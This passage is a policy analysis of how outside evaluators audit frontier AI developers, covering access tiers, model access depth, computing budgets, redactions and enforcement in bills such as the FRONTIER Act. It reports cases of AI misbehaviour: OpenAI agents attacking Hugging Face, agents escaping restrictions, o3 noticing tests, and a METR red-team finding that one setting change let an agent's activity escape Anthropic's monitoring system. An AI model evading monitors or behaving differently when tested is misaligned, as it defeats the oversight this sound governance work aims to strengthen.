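Anthropic also decides how far to trust each evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't need approval, but their work is subject to limited redactions, which they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. That prospect could give SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism, though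 it may well be as critical as the evidence requires.

METR's experience suggests that evaluators do not always lose their place when they criticize a developer. In October, Anthropic gave METR the highest of the three tiers, although METR had criticized the company's February 2026 risk report. This is one case, and public pressure for credible evaluators was unusually strong by then, but it shows that a developer may sometimes want an evaluator with a reputation for independence.

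In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the four outside assessors OpenAI named in November good choices, but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

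In many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones. Some vetting is reasonable, because evaluators may see information valuable to spies or competitors. But a general right of approval would let a company exclude a known critic without giving a reason. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that would require a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications to exclude someone.

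Goodfire, another of the four, raises a different problem because its role combines evaluation with repair. Its staff will use Goodfire's software to monitor OpenAI's training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, meaning how closely a model follows its developer's intentions. This may be valuable research, but if OpenAI pays for it, the rule against selling repairs to the companies one evaluates would probably require Goodfire to choose between evaluating OpenAI's models and repairing them.

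The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen so far may be a poor guide to which ones developers would choose under a compulsory audit. Both companies were trying to reassure a sceptical public, and an obscure or obliging evaluator would not have helped. A developer that only needs a signed report each year to comply with the law has much less reason to pay for a demanding evaluator.

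## What developers would have to let evaluators see

A fund could pay a strict evaluator $4 million and still learn very little if the developer gave the evaluator access only to the public version of its model. That version refuses dangerous requests, so testing it gives a poor idea of what the underlying model can do. Limits on how many questions an account can send may also leave too few answers for a reliable result. A more basic problem is that an evaluator who has to wait for the public release cannot find a danger before it reaches users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes all three problems.

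Documents raise the same difficulty. An evaluator who sees only the records a developer selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues quote.

### Kinds of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. An evaluator with black-box access can ask questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, which helps the evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or declined to try. The developer can also give black-box access to a version without safeguards, so even this kind of testing can go well beyond the public product.

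Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word. If a model gives a particular harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. The evaluator could read the probability directly if the developer disclosed it.

With white-box access, evaluators can examine all of a model's internal workings and train it further. Developers can provide this access through a controlled connection, so evaluators don't necessarily need a copy of the weights.

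Evaluators may also need earlier versions of the model, saved during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which went from mentioning that it might be in a test 2% of the time to more than 20% during one stage of its training. A model can also stop showing a worrying behaviour before training ends while keeping the underlying tendency. An evaluator who received only the finished model would miss these changes and could not trace their causes.

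Other risks depend on how the company uses its models internally. To assess these, evaluators need to read incident reports and logs of what AI agents have done, and to talk with the staff who run the safety systems. Staff can explain unwritten practices, though they may be less candid with an outsider.

Businesses that use a model hold some of the evidence, such as complaints and records of how it performs in practice, but they rarely know how the developer built it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its own automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency could not provide it completely or on time. They therefore propose requiring developers to share information with evaluators who are examining a customer's system.

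Finally, evaluators need enough time to design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and repeat the ones with surprising results. They can do this in several weeks, but in a few days they mostly have to run tests they already have.

### How much evaluators see now

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They found that the time allowed across the industry ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Brundage and colleagues explain much of this variation by noting that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

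The best evidence that deeper access matters comes from a test at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which then escaped monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone could not have found the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

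Access was narrower when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six after the company agreed to more visits. When they asked, OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts of what the agents wrote during the attack. But they could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they could not question or rerun the model involved to check their explanation of why the attack happened.

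*Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer give a specific reason for refusing any request. The terms METR has had at Anthropic since October come close to this. Access has improved quickly at the most willing companies, although each developer still decides whether to grant it. Charnock and Tlaie worked on both access papers, so the papers' shared support for deeper access is not two independent judgements. The monitoring flaw is stronger evidence for deeper access, because it is a specific discovery that outside testing would have missed.

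### Access terms in the proposals

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed access terms of any bill described here. The U.S. House text would require a very large developer to give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. This includes information about models the company uses only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access.

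The annual compliance auditor would have similar rights, but they would be less well protected. A developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and make it read documents on the premises, and the bill does not require those restrictions to be narrow. Developers below the "very large" tier would face only this auditor.

The clause on IVOs' access does not mention model weights, versions without safeguards or versions saved during training. An IVO could argue that it needs all three to judge whether a developer's safety measures work, and a regulation could settle the matter in advance. The bill also sets no waiting period before release. An IVO could ask for early access to a new model, but the developer could release the model before testing finished, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

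Hassabis's plan does address timing. He suggests 30 days for a voluntary review, or about 21 working days, which would be near the top of the range that Charnock and colleagues found. However, TechCentral quotes him as saying "up to 30 days before release", so a developer that handed over its model three days before release would also comply. A pre-release review would also miss any model that the company never releases.

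Americans for Responsible Innovation would have government examiners test models, including those for internal use, at critical points in development and deployment. Developers would also report on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. If a report raised concerns, the regulator could hire an IVO and give it "appropriate and secure access" to the company's internal records. The blueprint does not list what examiners or IVOs could demand, so the statute or later regulations would have to specify it.

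The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, also promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
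| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

They believe these levels match the Code's wording, but that is their interpretation. The levels would still be useful in a levy statute, because a fund could estimate the cost of each one and a developer would know in advance what it had to provide.

The AI Assessment Fund would rely on secure test environments and a protected channel for evaluators to report interference. The channel would help if a developer obstructed an agreed test, but it would be less useful if the developer had never agreed to the access.

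### Settling a disputed request

Kalkar and colleagues propose the fullest procedure for disagreements. Besides listing the evidence it needed, the IVO's pre-evaluation plan would state how it would get access and for how long. The licensing body would check that the request was proportionate to the risk. If the IVO later found that it needed more, the process would continue as follows:

1. The IVO records a request, with its reasons, its timing and the effect on the assessment.
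2. If the company objects, it proposes an alternative.
3. If the two sides cannot agree, an independent arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or whether its alternative is good enough. The ruling is final and legally binding.
4. If information is still missing, the IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. It may conclude that there is insufficient evidence.

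Suppose an IVO asks for the logs of every time a company's agents tried to evade their restrictions. The company says the logs would expose security weaknesses and offers a summary instead. The authority might accept the summary, or it might order the company to let the IVO read the full logs in a secure room. If the company had already deleted half of the logs, the IVO could decline to reach a conclusion about the missing period.

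The last step prevents a developer from earning a pass by withholding evidence. Its importance depends on the legal consequences of the result. If a model must pass before release, a finding of "insufficient evidence" keeps it off the market. If the law requires only an assessment, the developer could publish that finding and release the model anyway. This would embarrass the developer somewhat, but perhaps less than a finding that its model was dangerous.

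The arbitration authority would also need to rule quickly. A three-week dispute would use up most of a 30-day review, so the law should either set a short deadline for rulings or pause the review period until the authority rules.

### Who supplies the computing

Advanced evaluations can require a lot of computing, and *Embedded Assessments* lists generous usage limits among evaluators' needs. The FRONTIER Act's access clause does not mention computing or who pays for it. Developers often supply it as free credits, as OpenAI did for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

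The size of the allowance can decide what an evaluator finds. If an agent breaks out of its restrictions in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once is:

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Computing cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | $60,000 |

The $20 price is hypothetical. A developer that provided $6,000 in credits could say it had given the evaluator full access to the model, yet the evaluator would probably see nothing wrong.

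A developer that gives an evaluator credits can also see how the evaluator uses them. If it can read the test questions, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against this kind of gaming, which is hard to do when the tests run on the developer's own computers.

An evaluator needs a right to computing capacity as well as money from a fund to pay for it, because only the developer, or a cloud company acting for it, can run an unreleased model. The IVO's plan could state how many runs it required, and the developer would then have to supply the capacity for them and could not withdraw it. The fund could reserve some money for further runs in case the first results were alarming.

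### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they let evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or someone could steal an honest evaluator's password. Evaluators who work inside several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

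Other industries have dealt with similar worries. In American patent cases, lawyers for one company may inspect another's source code on a secured computer, but they can't remove copies and their inspections are logged. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the bank's systems but not alter them. *Embedded Assessments* suggests similar rules for AI evaluators, including company laptops, records of everything they open, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a rival.

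Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body, or a contractor it trusts, check the security of each IVO and its staff instead of leaving this to developers. An IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action.

Newer technical tools could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment that can process sensitive material without exposing it. In principle, an evaluator could test a model in one without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that privacy tools in general must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large-scale work.

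These safeguards answer some objections better than others. A developer can reasonably insist on keeping a model's weights on its own machines, because nobody can recall them after a leak. It has a much weaker case for refusing to show an incident report to a vetted evaluator in a locked room. The case for withholding training material falls between these two. *Embedded Assessments* argues that this material is mainly sensitive in bulk, so evaluators could examine a random sample.

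The legal risk is harder to remove. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that gives evaluators access may likewise create documents that plaintiffs later use against it, while a competitor that refuses access avoids the problem. This is an argument for compulsory access, which would expose all developers to the same risk.

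### What evaluators could publish

An evaluator with full access might still be unable to tell the public what it saw. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR had more freedom with an earlier report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it could publish without their approval, but it still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

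*Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of all the findings. Such a clause might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but if a developer used it, the public would learn only that a review had taken place.

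Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would prepare the public version of the IVO's report and explain each redaction. One permitted reason for a redaction is to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover a great deal of the report because the assessment is mainly meant to find out whether those mechanisms work. The federal attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could consult the full report.

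Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions of the report. The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, and a regulator or court would see it when the company had to correct something. A business using the model would learn how it performed in that business's setting, but not the developer's secrets. The public would get a structured statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. That is less than *Embedded Assessments* asks for, and outside experts would find it difficult to check the reasoning.

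### Which promises are enforceable

| Proposal | What happens if a developer refuses access |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A penalty of up to $1 million a day, and possibly a court order |
| Kalkar and colleagues | A binding ruling, and a finding of insufficient evidence if gaps remain |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Penalties set by statute, but no specific one for refusing access |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | No penalty |
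| Hassabis, compulsory stage | The model could not pass, so the developer could not deploy it in the American market |
| AI Assessment Fund | The evaluator could report interference, but no law would compel access |

The FRONTIER Act's penalty is small relative to a large developer's revenue. Refusing access for a month would cost Anthropic up to $30 million, or roughly six hours' revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate of about $127 million a day. A developer trying to hide a serious flaw might choose to pay. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is therefore more important, because a company that defied the order would be in contempt.

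Someone would first have to report the refusal. The bill lets an IVO refer violations to the attorney general, but an IVO hoping to keep its client might only note in its report that records were missing. The Under Secretary would see that note and could raise the matter with the attorney general. An IVO paid from a pooled fund would have less to lose by making the referral itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a stronger remedy for disputes between a developer and the government over whether a safety measure is adequate. The developer would have to stop further development or deployment until the two resolved the dispute. Applying the same rule to withheld evidence would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, since a month's delay could cost far more than $30 million. It would also give examiners great power over a company's schedule, so disputes would need quick,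 independent rulings.

Hassabis's voluntary stage puts no such pressure on developers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in TechCentral that comparable international standards bodies worked because countries or companies that ignored them faced real penalties. With voluntary compliance, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis expects developers to value the prestige of being tested, which may persuade them to take part but gives them little reason to hand over embarrassing evidence.

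The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on agreements with those companies for access. A contract can be enforceable, but a small nonprofit is unlikely to sue a company whose cooperation it needs. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and in the worst cases to a government body. A board can overrule managers who withhold records, but a government body could do so only if a law gave it that power.
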